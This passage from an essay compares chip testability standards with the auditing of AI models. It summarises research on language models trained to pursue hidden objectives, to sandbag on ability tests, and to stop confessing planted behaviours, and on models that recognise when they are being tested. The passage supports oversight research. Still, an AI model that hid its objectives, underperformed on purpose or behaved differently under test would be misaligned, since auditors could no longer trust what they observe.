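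The standard was voluntary, but buyers could encourage chip makers to follow it. A company could specify boundary scan when it ordered custom chips, and choose standard parts that had it wherever possible. By late 1994, 24 companies were selling more than 120 standard components with boundary scan. Another 22 offered it in custom chips and 12 in programmable ones, and 14 makers of design software supported it. The selection of standard components was still small, and many boards must have had connections that the method could test only partly or not at all. According to the Japanese museum, boundary scan came into wide use as chip packages gained more pins and their contacts moved underneath.

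### The Pentagon's testability programme

The Department of Defense had much the same interest in repair as IBM, because it had to keep the radars, aircraft and missiles it bought working for years. Unlike IBM, it relied on contractors to design them. Testability also had a broader meaning in weapons than in chip making. It covered whole electronic systems and included fault isolation, which means finding out which part to replace.

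The department began its testability programme in 1978, a year after the Air Force had started a smaller one. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the effort in *Testing and Maintenance of Weapon Systems May Be Enhanced by the Design* (1982). GAO supported the programme and thought it promising, but urged caution because earlier attempts had disappointed. In the 1960s and 1970s, contractors had given many weapons built-in test, circuits and software that check the equipment from inside. Many of these tests, especially in aircraft electronics, raised frequent false alarms, so maintenance crews spent time on equipment that was working properly. The tests had made some weapons less available and more expensive to own.

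GAO cited two examples from its earlier work. The automatic test equipment for the F-15 fighter had contributed to the aircraft's poor readiness, partly because three levels of equipment used incompatible software. On the Army's AH-1 helicopter, the subsystem that launched and guided missiles averaged only about 100 hours between failures of critical parts. The main causes were unreliable electronic modules and the built-in test equipment.

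There was little evidence that the new programme would do better. Its supporters promised faster repairs, fewer spare parts and lower lifetime costs, but GAO found that none had substantiated these claims. A joint project of industry and the military services said weapons could be available up to 30% more of the time, but nobody had the data to check this. A 1976 Navy study had claimed that built-in test would more than pay for itself over a weapon's life, but it used projections because no actual cost data existed.

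Nobody had measured the drawbacks either. A document from the services' logistics commanders listed higher spending on development and hardware, more circuits that could fail, and extra weight, space and power. Officials agreed that they had not shown the programme to be cost-effective. They said a study would be useful but they lacked the data for one. They also said that for some weapons they might want testability whatever it cost, because readiness mattered so much.

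The services were issuing orders anyway. A new Air Force policy required all future systems to have "100-percent fault detection/fault isolation capability". The Navy told its managers to include testability in all contract specifications, although a senior Navy official said the service lacked the design methods and tools to do this adequately. The Army had done little because it lacked funds.

The Air Force's figure was very demanding. Even the IBM chip described earlier, with its thousands of scan latches, fell slightly short of 100%, counting only stuck-at faults. In a radar, connectors work loose and power supplies drift, and nobody can list everything that might fail. A demand for perfect detection could also make the older problem worse, since it gives contractors a reason to make their tests oversensitive.

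GAO recommended that the department determine whether the benefits exceeded the costs before making testability a formal part of buying weapons. It proposed collecting data on costs and reliability, then building one system designed for testability and comparing it with a similar one designed the usual way. This comparison would have been good evidence for or against a mandate, and it didn't require a definition of perfect testability.

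### MIL-STD-2165 and the problem of penalties

The Department of Defense issued the formal order, *Testability Program for Electronic Systems and Equipments*, also known as MIL-STD-2165, on 26 January 1985. Most of it describes seven tasks for contractors. A contractor had to make one part of its organisation responsible for testability and write a plan, hold design reviews, set out how it would collect data from the factory and the field, and work out requirements for each part of the system. It then had to analyse the design in two stages and contribute to demonstrations of how easily crews could maintain the equipment.

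MIL-STD-2165 called for "sufficient, achievable, and affordable" testability, but it did not require scan or any other technique, and it set no general level of fault detection. It left specific numbers to the office buying the weapon, which could also choose the tasks that suited its project. Designers could trade testability off against other goals. If the buying office asked for no particular result, a contractor could carry out every task, file every report and still deliver equipment that was hard to test.

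The standard was flexible because it had to cover a wide range of equipment. *Testability* (Droste and Parsons, 1989) reports that all new weapon-system contracts required its use by then, and the same percentage would hardly suit both a missile that sits in storage and a radio that soldiers repair every week.

Two years after the standard appeared, GAO's *Weapon Systems* (1987) reported that the performance of the Army's automatic diagnostic equipment varied, but that neither the built-in nor the external equipment worked as expected in operational tests. Contractors had generally put weapon performance ahead of ease of maintenance. The Army had not given them specific diagnostic requirements in their contracts, or guidance on how to divide the work between built-in and external equipment. Tests of the diagnostics were limited and lagged behind tests of the weapons. In some cases, the Army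 later spent large sums improving the software.

Weapons in operational tests by 1987 had probably been designed before MIL-STD-2165 existed, and GAO counted the standard's adoption among the Army's steps to improve matters, so the findings do not show that the standard had failed. They are better evidence of what happens when a buyer wants testable equipment but does not put a specific requirement in the contract. The contractors put performance first, much as commercial chip designers did.

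GAO advised the Army to give contractors specific requirements where possible, and to develop and evaluate incentives and penalties that would encourage them to comply. The Army chose four systems on which to try model requirements, and set up a working group to consider incentives and penalties. According to GAO, the group concluded that the Army could not assess either until it had ways to verify the diagnostics. GAO accepted this as a long-term solution and closed the recommendation as implemented, although the Army had not adopted any penalties.

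A decade later, engineers were still trying to agree on what to measure. In *P1522*, Kaufman and Sheppard (1999) complain that MIL-STD-2165 had no precise, unambiguous definitions of measurable testability. It relied mostly on a weighted checklist. Even the basic measure, the fraction of faults detected, had two definitions in the standard, and users had developed many more. Some versions counted faults that the equipment had detected, and others counted faults that it should be able to detect. Some included only automatic detection, while others allowed any means.

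In *Formal Specification of Testability Metrics in IEEE P1522*, Sheppard and Kaufman give the standard's two definitions of fault detection: the share of all faults that the test equipment detects, and the share of all detectable faults that it detects. Suppose a radar has 1,000 possible faults, of which 800 are detectable, and its built-in test finds 760. It scores 76% under the first definition and 95% under the second. If the contract required 90%, the contractor would fail under the first and pass under the second. Software tools also differed in how they calculated the measures. Sheppard and Kaufman call such figures "marketing" when nobody knows their basis.

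False alarms were even harder to control. They were the main complaint about built-in test in 1982, but Kaufman and Sheppard say nobody could measure the false-alarm rate of equipment in the field. An alarm that a mechanic cannot reproduce on the bench may have been false or may have come from a fault that appears only in flight, so a penalty for false alarms would have led to arguments over which alarms were real.

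### From standard to handbook

MIL-STD-2165 lost its force in a reform that had little to do with testability. On 29 June 1994, Defense Secretary William Perry signed the Department of Defense memorandum *Specifications & Standards* (1994), which changed how the department bought almost everything. Buyers now had to describe the performance they wanted or, if that was impractical, use a non-government standard. They could use a military standard only as a last resort and with a waiver. Managers could treat management and manufacturing standards only as guidance.

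Perry wanted access to the latest commercial technology and a larger pool of suppliers at lower cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement* reported his view that military specifications had isolated the defence industry from the rest of American business. He argued that this raised costs, slowed responses and left weapons with older technology than new commercial products. The White House's *New Ways of Doing Business* put the number of military specifications and standards at 31,000. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1994) reported that the department had been trying for more than twenty years to rely on them less, with only modest success.

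The testability standard became the Department of Defense's *Testability Handbook for Systems and Equipments* (1995) on 31 July of that year. The change went beyond the title. When the department turned a related standard on diagnostics into a handbook, *Integrated Diagnostics* (1997), it changed only the cover page, which now said that contractors could disregard the handbook if anyone cited it as a requirement. The testability handbook likewise still opens by saying that "this standard prescribes" a uniform approach.

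Nobody has to follow the handbook now, but the department validated it in 2014, and catalogues still list it as active. The department's Defense Standardization Council would have to approve restoring it as a standard. The Department of Defense's *Military Standards and Specifications Requiring Defense Standardization Council Approval to Reinstate* (2011) notes the return of a few other documents, including standards on parts for space launchers and on designing equipment for human users. It has no such note for MIL-STD-2165, so the department had evidently not found that standard worth restoring by then.

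Engineers tried to fill the gap with a civilian standard. Kaufman and Sheppard belonged to an IEEE committee that started in 1997 to define testability measures with mathematical precision, so that buyers could write them into contracts and enforce them. IEEE (2005) published the result as standard 1522 and withdrew it in 2010. The boundary-scan standard, IEEE 1149.1, fared much better, with a new edition in 2001. One difference is that IEEE 1149.1 describes a particular piece of circuitry that a company can use as soon as it builds it, while standard 1522 only gave methods for calculating figures.

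### Whether any law played a part

The histories by Pateras and the Synopsys writers mention no law that required companies to make commercial chips testable. Neither is a legal survey, so such a law could still have existed somewhere. But an account of why designers accepted scan would probably have mentioned a legal duty to make every chip several percent larger. Emissions rules do require carmakers to install diagnostic systems, but they do not require chip designers to use scan.

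The closest thing to an outside requirement in the history of commercial chips is ISO 26262, an international safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles. Self-test for a chip's logic had long been a niche technique, because it usually took up a lot of area and could slow the chip down. Pateras reports that it began to spread rapidly around 2015, as chip designers tried to meet the standard's demands for testing chips inside the car. The drawbacks had hardly changed, but designers now accepted them because an important group of customers needed the result. Pateras was marketing test products at the time and may have exaggerated the speed of the change, but the case is still more useful to supporters of a requirement than the history of scan.

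MIL-STD-2165 is harder to assess, since nobody seems to have made the comparison that GAO proposed. It required contractors to plan for testing and put someone in charge of it. Kaufman and Sheppard say many commercial developers also used it voluntarily as a guide, because industry had nothing equivalent. Military research money may have helped testable design spread too. In 1982 the Navy was following how designers built testability into the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme, a large military effort to develop advanced chips. But the adoption of scan probably did not depend on the order to contractors. Designers of large commercial chips were already using scan by the early 1990s, and its use continued to grow after the standard became a handbook.

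The military order was also much harder to enforce than a buyer's request for boundary scan. A board maker could send a test sequence through a chip's port and see whether the chip responded as IEEE 1149.1 specifies. By 1994, design software could generate that sequence automatically. The Army could check that a contractor had written its testability plan and held its reviews, but it had no agreed way to check how well the finished diagnostics worked.

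## What carries over from chips to AI models and what does not

Examiners of AI models, like the Army with its diagnostics, have no agreed measure, and they face problems that chip makers never had. But the reasons that testing a chip from its pins failed mostly apply to models too.

### What carries over

A tester who can only access a chip's pins sees only a small part of what the chip is doing. Similarly, a language model computes many activations for every token it writes, but its user sees only the token.

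A model also has far too many possible inputs to test them all. One that accepts 50,000 different tokens has about 2 × 10^56 possible twelve-token prompts, more than the 2^180 (about 1.5 × 10^54) combinations of input and state in Lam's example chip. Testers can try only a tiny sample, which may not include the input that reveals a fault. The model that wrote secure code for 2023 and insecure code for 2024 resembles the 16-bit counter with a stuck highest bit, which works correctly until pulse 32,768.

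The third parallel, that access is cheap to plan early and expensive to add later, is weaker. Nobody can add a scan chain to a finished chip, but researchers can build tools for inspecting a finished model, although this can be expensive. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) deals with tools that translate activations into English, and points out that an auditor will often receive a fine-tuned copy of a model, one with some further training. Training a new translator for each copy would cost more than the audit, but an existing translator may still work. When the researchers applied one to three copies that each concealed a different secret word, it gave a different answer for each copy on the same text.

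### No design to match

A scan test finds manufacturing defects in individual chips whose design is assumed to be good. Copies of an AI model are identical files, so defective copies are hardly a concern. People worry instead about the original model, which they can't check against a design because it was produced by training.

Training can produce surprising methods even for simple tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind people use to add hours on a clock. The model had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal down into waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. An examiner who looked inside the model for a method a person might use, such as adding the numbers and carrying, would not have found it, even though the model's answers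 were right.

Supporters of the analogy can reply that chip makers check designs as well as manufactured copies. Before manufacture, they run functional tests to check whether a circuit does what its users need. A developer could similarly specify how a model should behave and test it against that specification. Internal access also helps with design errors, as engineers found when they used boundary scan on new boards. This is a good reply, but those engineers had a circuit diagram showing what each bit was for.

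Other models might partly replace the missing design. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that looks for activity in a model that cannot be explained by the activity of a panel of reference models. To test it, the researchers gave two models hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The unexplained activity included patterns that responded to text naming the dessert. The objective stood out because the reference models had nothing like it. The method would not flag flattery, for example, if every reference model had also learned to flatter its users.

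### The missing fault model

Fault coverage is a number because engineers agree on what to count, which is usually stuck lines.

To build something similar for AI, researchers would have to divide a network into parts, list the ways each part can go wrong, insert each fault into a model, and see whether a test catches it. They would also need evidence that tests which catch the listed faults tend to catch unlisted ones. Inserting faults is easy, since anyone with the weights can change them. Dividing the network is much harder. Single units respond to unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, do too. Some representations seem to span several layers, while a whole layer seems too coarse to study as one part.

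*When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, by a former chief regulator, contrasts language models with the models banks use to estimate possible losses. When a bank's model fails a check against real results, risk managers can trace the failure to a component, such as an out-of-date data series, and fix it, but they cannot do this with a language model.

It is also unclear what should count as a fault in an AI model. A stuck line is a fault whatever the chip is for. But if a model flatters its users because training rewarded flattery, every part of it may be working as trained, and whether the flattery is a fault depends on what people want from the model.

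The stuck-at model of chip faults was crude, since it left out shorts and broken wires, but manufacturers still found it very useful. AI researchers could likewise start with a rough list of bad behaviours and improve it.

Researchers have begun to test auditors on AI models with deliberately planted faults. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The share of these behaviours that an auditor finds somewhat resembles fault coverage in chip testing, but it depends heavily on how the behaviours were planted. When models had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on average. When models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger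 training, auditors succeeded in 22.2%. In a chip, by contrast, a stuck line is the same fault whatever caused it. Chip makers could also compare their predictions with large numbers of real defective chips, but nobody has a similar supply of models with known faults that arose without being planted.

### Reading a value and knowing what it means

A scan chain gives engineers access to values inside a chip. In a neural network, as Barez and colleagues note, internal states are already easy to observe and change, so whoever holds the weights has what chip engineers call complete controllability and observability. An outside examiner may have neither, but a contract or a law could grant both without any change to the architecture.

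An engineer who reads a 1 from a flip-flop can look at the diagram and see that it is the top bit of a counter. A researcher who reads 0.83 from a unit in a language model has no such diagram. One recent attempt to supply the meaning comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activations from one point in the model and writes a description of them in English. The second sees only the description and tries to recreate the activations. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close match, which the researchers score as

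share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the recreated activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect match. Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

To check whether the descriptions meant anything, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the descriptions already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers then edited the text to describe a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed about half the time. This is good evidence that the description had picked up something real, but a scan chain has to load the right bits far more reliably than that to be useful for testing a chip.

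The descriptions can also be false. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports one that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. People can catch this kind of error by looking at the text, but they can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing point out that a description could earn its reward just by repeating the text the model had read. They also found that with longer training, the recreated activations kept improving while the descriptions became less useful for some purposes, such as revealing how a model had solved a maths problem.

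At their best, the descriptions reveal things a model cannot report. Bazzani and Mossing asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better reading descriptions of its own activations than reading the original text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions had less to add.

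Supporters of a requirement can argue that models should be built to be readable because their activations are hard to interpret. Chip designers added scan to reach bits whose meaning they already knew. AI developers can already read every activation but do not know what it means, so supporters can say that they should choose designs that make the meaning clearer, as researchers have tried to do with sparse weights. This argument is reasonable, but the success of scan is not evidence for it, because designers did not need scan to tell them what the bits meant.

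### Training around the test

Testing a chip does not change it, but training can change a model so that it passes a test while keeping the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues wanted to make their models harder to audit, so they collected prompts that had led the models to confess hidden behaviours, rewrote the answers to remove anything revealing, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. The models then confessed much less often but kept the behaviours.

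In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models and a second team, the auditors, tried to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. Some models had learned to imitate a weaker model, and the auditors could not reliably detect them from their answers. Classifiers that used the models' activations were more promising, but they raised false alarms on harmless models that the first team had given odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors misjudged most of the models, even after they were allowed to train the models themselves.

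A model may also recognise a test without anyone having trained it to. Anthropic found signs of this in descriptions of Claude's activations on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and in less than 1% of the real conversations it examined. The signs also appeared 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned any suspicion. Nobody can confirm what a model suspects, but the signs became less common, or at least no more common, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test prompts more realistic.

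Inspection has the advantage that a model cannot detect it, because the model computes the same activations whether or not anyone records them. Developers lose this advantage if they train the model to produce reassuring readings.

### What auditors found with and without internal access

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a model's hidden objective. Its researchers had trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from the reward model, the program that grades answers during training, even where the program rewarded the wrong things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the training, which began with invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that advised people to see a doctor. Further training taught the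 model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

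This result supports the case for inspectable models less than it seems to. Only one team worked from outside, and the others had the training data as well as the weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task relied crucially on the data. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents, so that researchers could repeat the exercise many times and measure what each tool added. Agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents and failed when it did not. The tool may have mainly been a complicated way to search the training data. If so, access to the developer's records would have helped as much as an inspectable model.

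Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the new activation descriptions by repeating the exercise with tools that had never trained on the invented documents. Agents with the descriptions identified the objective only 12 to 15% of the time, but agents without them did so less than 3% of the time, even with other internal tools. Earlier research had also shown which layer to examine, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know. At a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. By contrast, agents that could only search the documents from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the fictitious study almost immediately.

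Sheshadri and colleagues compared internal and external tools on their 56 models. They gave an AI investigator one tool at a time and counted a run as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools, all of them external. These tools used another AI model to produce many varied prompts, for example to make the target continue raw text or write the user's next message. An ordinary chat window does not allow prompts like these, so even the external audits needed more access than the public has.

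Internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confessing. Sometimes a tool found good evidence and the investigator failed to use it. For example, one model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed patterns related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

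In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) warn that a tool for inspecting a model's internals can look useful when plain questioning would have given the same answer. They trained 720 small models to apply hidden yes-or-no rules to ten pieces of information. For example, a model might say yes if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining it. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's answers and had to predict others.

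When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. Otherwise, the best tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. These tools estimate how strongly each piece of information influences the answer. Sparse autoencoders and most of the others gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain in accuracy from any internal tool:

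gain ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information the tool gives about the model's answers beyond what the auditor has already learned by questioning the model. If questioning has revealed everything, I is zero even for a perfect tool. The case for inspection is therefore strongest for models that cannot or do not explain themselves.

Researchers had planted the behaviour in all these experiments, but *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies behaviour that nobody planted. The model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The researchers collected many experiments like this and asked AI agents to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Three kinds of internal tool, including sparse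 autoencoders and the new descriptions, gave the agents no advantage over reading the conversation.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find because they leave something out of place inside the model. For example, a secret word may be active when nothing in the conversation relates to it. In the Gemma case, the cause was visible in the prompt, but an auditor needed to know that the names caused the error, and the tools almost never made such a connection explicit.

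The descriptions have also helped with real models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired English prompts with answers still in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues examined this case and three others that Anthropic's researchers had published. In each, another Claude model could guess the cause from an account of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that only inspection could have found the answer, though the tool can still help to support a guess.

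Their null result has limits too. Anyone with access to the model could have answered these questions without an internal tool, by changing the prompt and seeing what happened. Auditors most want such tools where they cannot run a clean experiment, for example to learn whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. The agents were also limited to reading activations, and methods that change them might do better.

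### Whether safety depends on inspection

Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher at Princeton, told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Companies can filter a model's answers before users see them, for example, without looking inside the model. Kapoor also warns of a "fallacy of inscrutability", the belief that people cannot responsibly use or regulate a system they do not fully understand. People expect most technologies to work reliably in real conditions but do not ask for complete transparency.

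*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) makes a similar case in law. It argues that regulators should rely more on validation, which means checking that a system's outputs are accurate and consistent, because explanations can be expensive and can mislead people into trusting bad advice. But it would still require developers to invest in explainability where the cost is reasonable and the benefits are significant.

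Kapoor is surely right that interpretability is not sufficient. Even Barez and colleagues, who are much more hopeful about it, accept that finding the mechanism behind a behaviour does not guarantee control over it. Whether interpretability is necessary depends on how well tests predict a model's behaviour in use. A large and varied set of test cases may be enough for a tool that reads medical scans, but it is less convincing for a model that can distinguish a test from real work.

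Barez and colleagues add that external tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot show that it lacks one. They think showing that requires internal analysis, but they also say that today's explanations are often incomplete, and an analysis that traces one route to a behaviour may miss another. A developer required to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability could not yet do so by either method.

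## Models trained so that their internal workings can be read

An explanation of a model may be incomplete because the tool that produced it is poor, or because the model is too tangled for any tool to explain. Researchers who think the problem lies in the model have tried to train more readable ones. Their experiments are the best evidence on whether developers can build more inspectable models.

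Adebayo (2024) argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* that using tools to explain a model after it has been trained is like "reading tea leaves". Adebayo has a commercial interest in this argument as head of Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models, but the argument rests partly on experiments. Fifteen popular methods for explaining an image-recognition model still produced plausible explanations when the model's last layer contained random numbers. Sparse autoencoders find different patterns in the same model if their own training starts from different random numbers. Adebayo concludes that such tools cannot be reliable unless training makes the model organise its knowledge in the way the tools assume. That is probably too pessimistic, since the simple classifier that detected the 2024 trigger worked well on a model trained in the ordinary way. But detecting the trigger was much easier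 than explaining a whole model, because the researchers already knew what the classifier should detect.

### Why ordinary models are hard to read

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network fits in more concepts than it has neurons (the units in its layers) by storing each concept as a pattern across several neurons.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to record three concepts: cats, tax and rain. It could use these patterns of activation:

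- cats: (1, 0)
- tax: (−0.5, 0.87)
- rain: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the concept's pattern, adds the results, and treats a negative total as zero. If a text is only about cats, the activations are 1 and 0. The check for cats gives 1, and the checks for tax and rain both give −0.5, which counts as zero. If the text is about cats and tax, the two patterns add up to (0.5, 0.87). The checks for cats and tax then each give 0.5, and the check for rain gives zero. These results are weaker but still right. The patterns cancel out only when all three concepts occur together, so the arrangement works well if the concepts seldom do, as is true of most concepts.

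But it makes the network harder to read. If the first neuron's activation is −0.5, the text could be about tax or rain. A real model has far more neurons and concepts.

Connections are hard to read for a similar reason. They would be hard to read even if researchers knew every concept's pattern, according to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the inner workings of language models. All the connections share a limited number of channels between layers, so two concepts that never interact in real text can appear strongly connected. Such a connection is either irrelevant to the model's behaviour or slightly harmful.

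Ordinary models may be less tangled than this theory suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with its ordinary neurons as with sparse autoencoders, and they traced circuits using the neurons directly. If that holds for the largest models, training them to be readable would make less difference.

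### Training with most weights set to zero

OpenAI researchers tried to discourage superposition by giving each neuron only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code written by other OpenAI models. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained nonzero in the sparsest models.

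The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each of which asks the model to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to work out whether a variable holds a piece of text or a set of items, because Python adds to them in different ways. For each task, a pruning program looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. To test whether the model needed a part, the program froze that part at its average activation. It tried to minimise

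task error + c × (number of parts kept)

where c determines how strongly the program favours a small circuit. The finished circuit had to reach a loss, or prediction error, of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. The researchers also ran the reverse test, freezing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. Performance on the task collapsed, so the model relied on those parts.

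### The circuit that closes a quotation

The circuit that determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark is small enough to describe completely. It has 12 nodes, which are neurons or channels that carry a single number, and 9 edges, which are the nonzero weights connecting them.

One of its components, an attention head, multiplies a number from each earlier token, called the key, by a number from the current token, called the query. It then copies forward another number, called the value, mainly from the earlier tokens with the highest products.

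The circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks. Its activation is positive for both kinds.
2. Another neuron in the same layer identifies the kind. Its activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector's output as its key. The query at the end of the text is practically constant, so the head picks out the opening quotation mark.
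4. The head copies forward the output of the neuron that identifies the kind. A positive number makes the model write a double mark, and a negative number makes it write a single one.

The two neurons and the attention head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers think that with so few connections, someone might be able to work out the mechanism without knowing the task in advance.

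They also used a circuit to predict mistakes. In another task, the model has to close a list with one square bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. The researchers found that the model marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. If the average is high enough, it writes two closing brackets. This is a poor method because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens, but only 0.01 among 200. The researchers predicted that the model would forget the second closing bracket in long lists, and it did. They also made the model add an unnecessary bracket by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

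Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake with long lists. This is the paper's best result for supporters of a requirement, because looking inside a readable model revealed a fault that ordinary models share. A tester might have found the fault without the circuit, but the circuit gave a reason to try long lists.

### What the method cannot yet do

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The other two were harder than the quotation circuit. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the researchers' description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task, and an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would have none.

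Some neurons in the sparse models still respond to several concepts, particularly in more complex tasks. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made it both more capable and easier to read. But the researchers could not keep the circuits readable with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. More training data generally improved predictions and made circuits larger.

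A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits built for multiplying blocks, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Even a chip designed for sparse models could not run them as efficiently as today's chips run dense ones, because it would need extra area for wiring to bring each weight to the right place. The researchers think the training method and the software can be improved, but that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the ability of the leading models. So far their method resembles Reddy's easily tested circuits, which needed too many gates to be practical.

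The circuits may also be misleading. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the extracted circuits do not match what the model computes. This can happen because the pruning program accepts any small part of the model that gives the right answers when everything else is frozen, even if the whole model does the task in another way. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, which replaces the activations of each supposedly irrelevant part with activations from other texts instead of with their average. The bracket circuit is some evidence in the researchers' favour, since their prediction about long lists held for the complete model. But it is only one circuit, and an auditor would need to know which of the others to trust.

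### Bridges to ordinary models

Even if nobody can afford to build a leading model with sparse weights, a sparse model might help explain a dense one. OpenAI's researchers tried this by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" between them. At each layer, one part of the bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training rewards both accurate translation and matching the dense model's predictions when a computation starts in one model and switches to the other partway through.

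The researchers tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. They gave it text that opened with a double quotation mark, found the channel in the sparse model that recorded the kind of mark, and changed that channel's value to the one for a single mark. When they translated this change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. They also tried to make the model end a line with a colon instead of starting a new line, which worked, but the effect was weaker.

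These are early results on a tiny model, but they matter for the form of any requirement. A bridge is applied to an existing model and leaves it unchanged. If bridges worked on the leading models, developers could keep building dense ones and train a sparse companion for inspection. Training the companion would still take a lot of computing, which the researchers suggest reducing by limiting the training to a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) likewise tries to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models.

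At least one member of OpenAI's team would prefer not to train special models. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, this researcher calls having to train them "a downside of our approach", but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

### Checking one weight at a time

OpenAI's method starts from a known task, which is a serious weakness for auditing. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this by asking what individual weights do across all kinds of text. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered. The researchers then put the weight back only where the rule applied, and calculated

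recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) / (loss with the weight removed − normal loss)

A recovery of 1 means that the rule covers every place where the weight matters. Putting the weight back only where the rule does not apply should recover almost nothing. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable if its rule recovered at least 75% of the increase in loss and the opposite rule recovered at most 25%. The result had to hold reliably on new text, and the rule could not apply to more than half of all tokens. For example, removing one weight raised the loss by 0.00042, and the rule "the token is *import* or *from*" recovered all of it.

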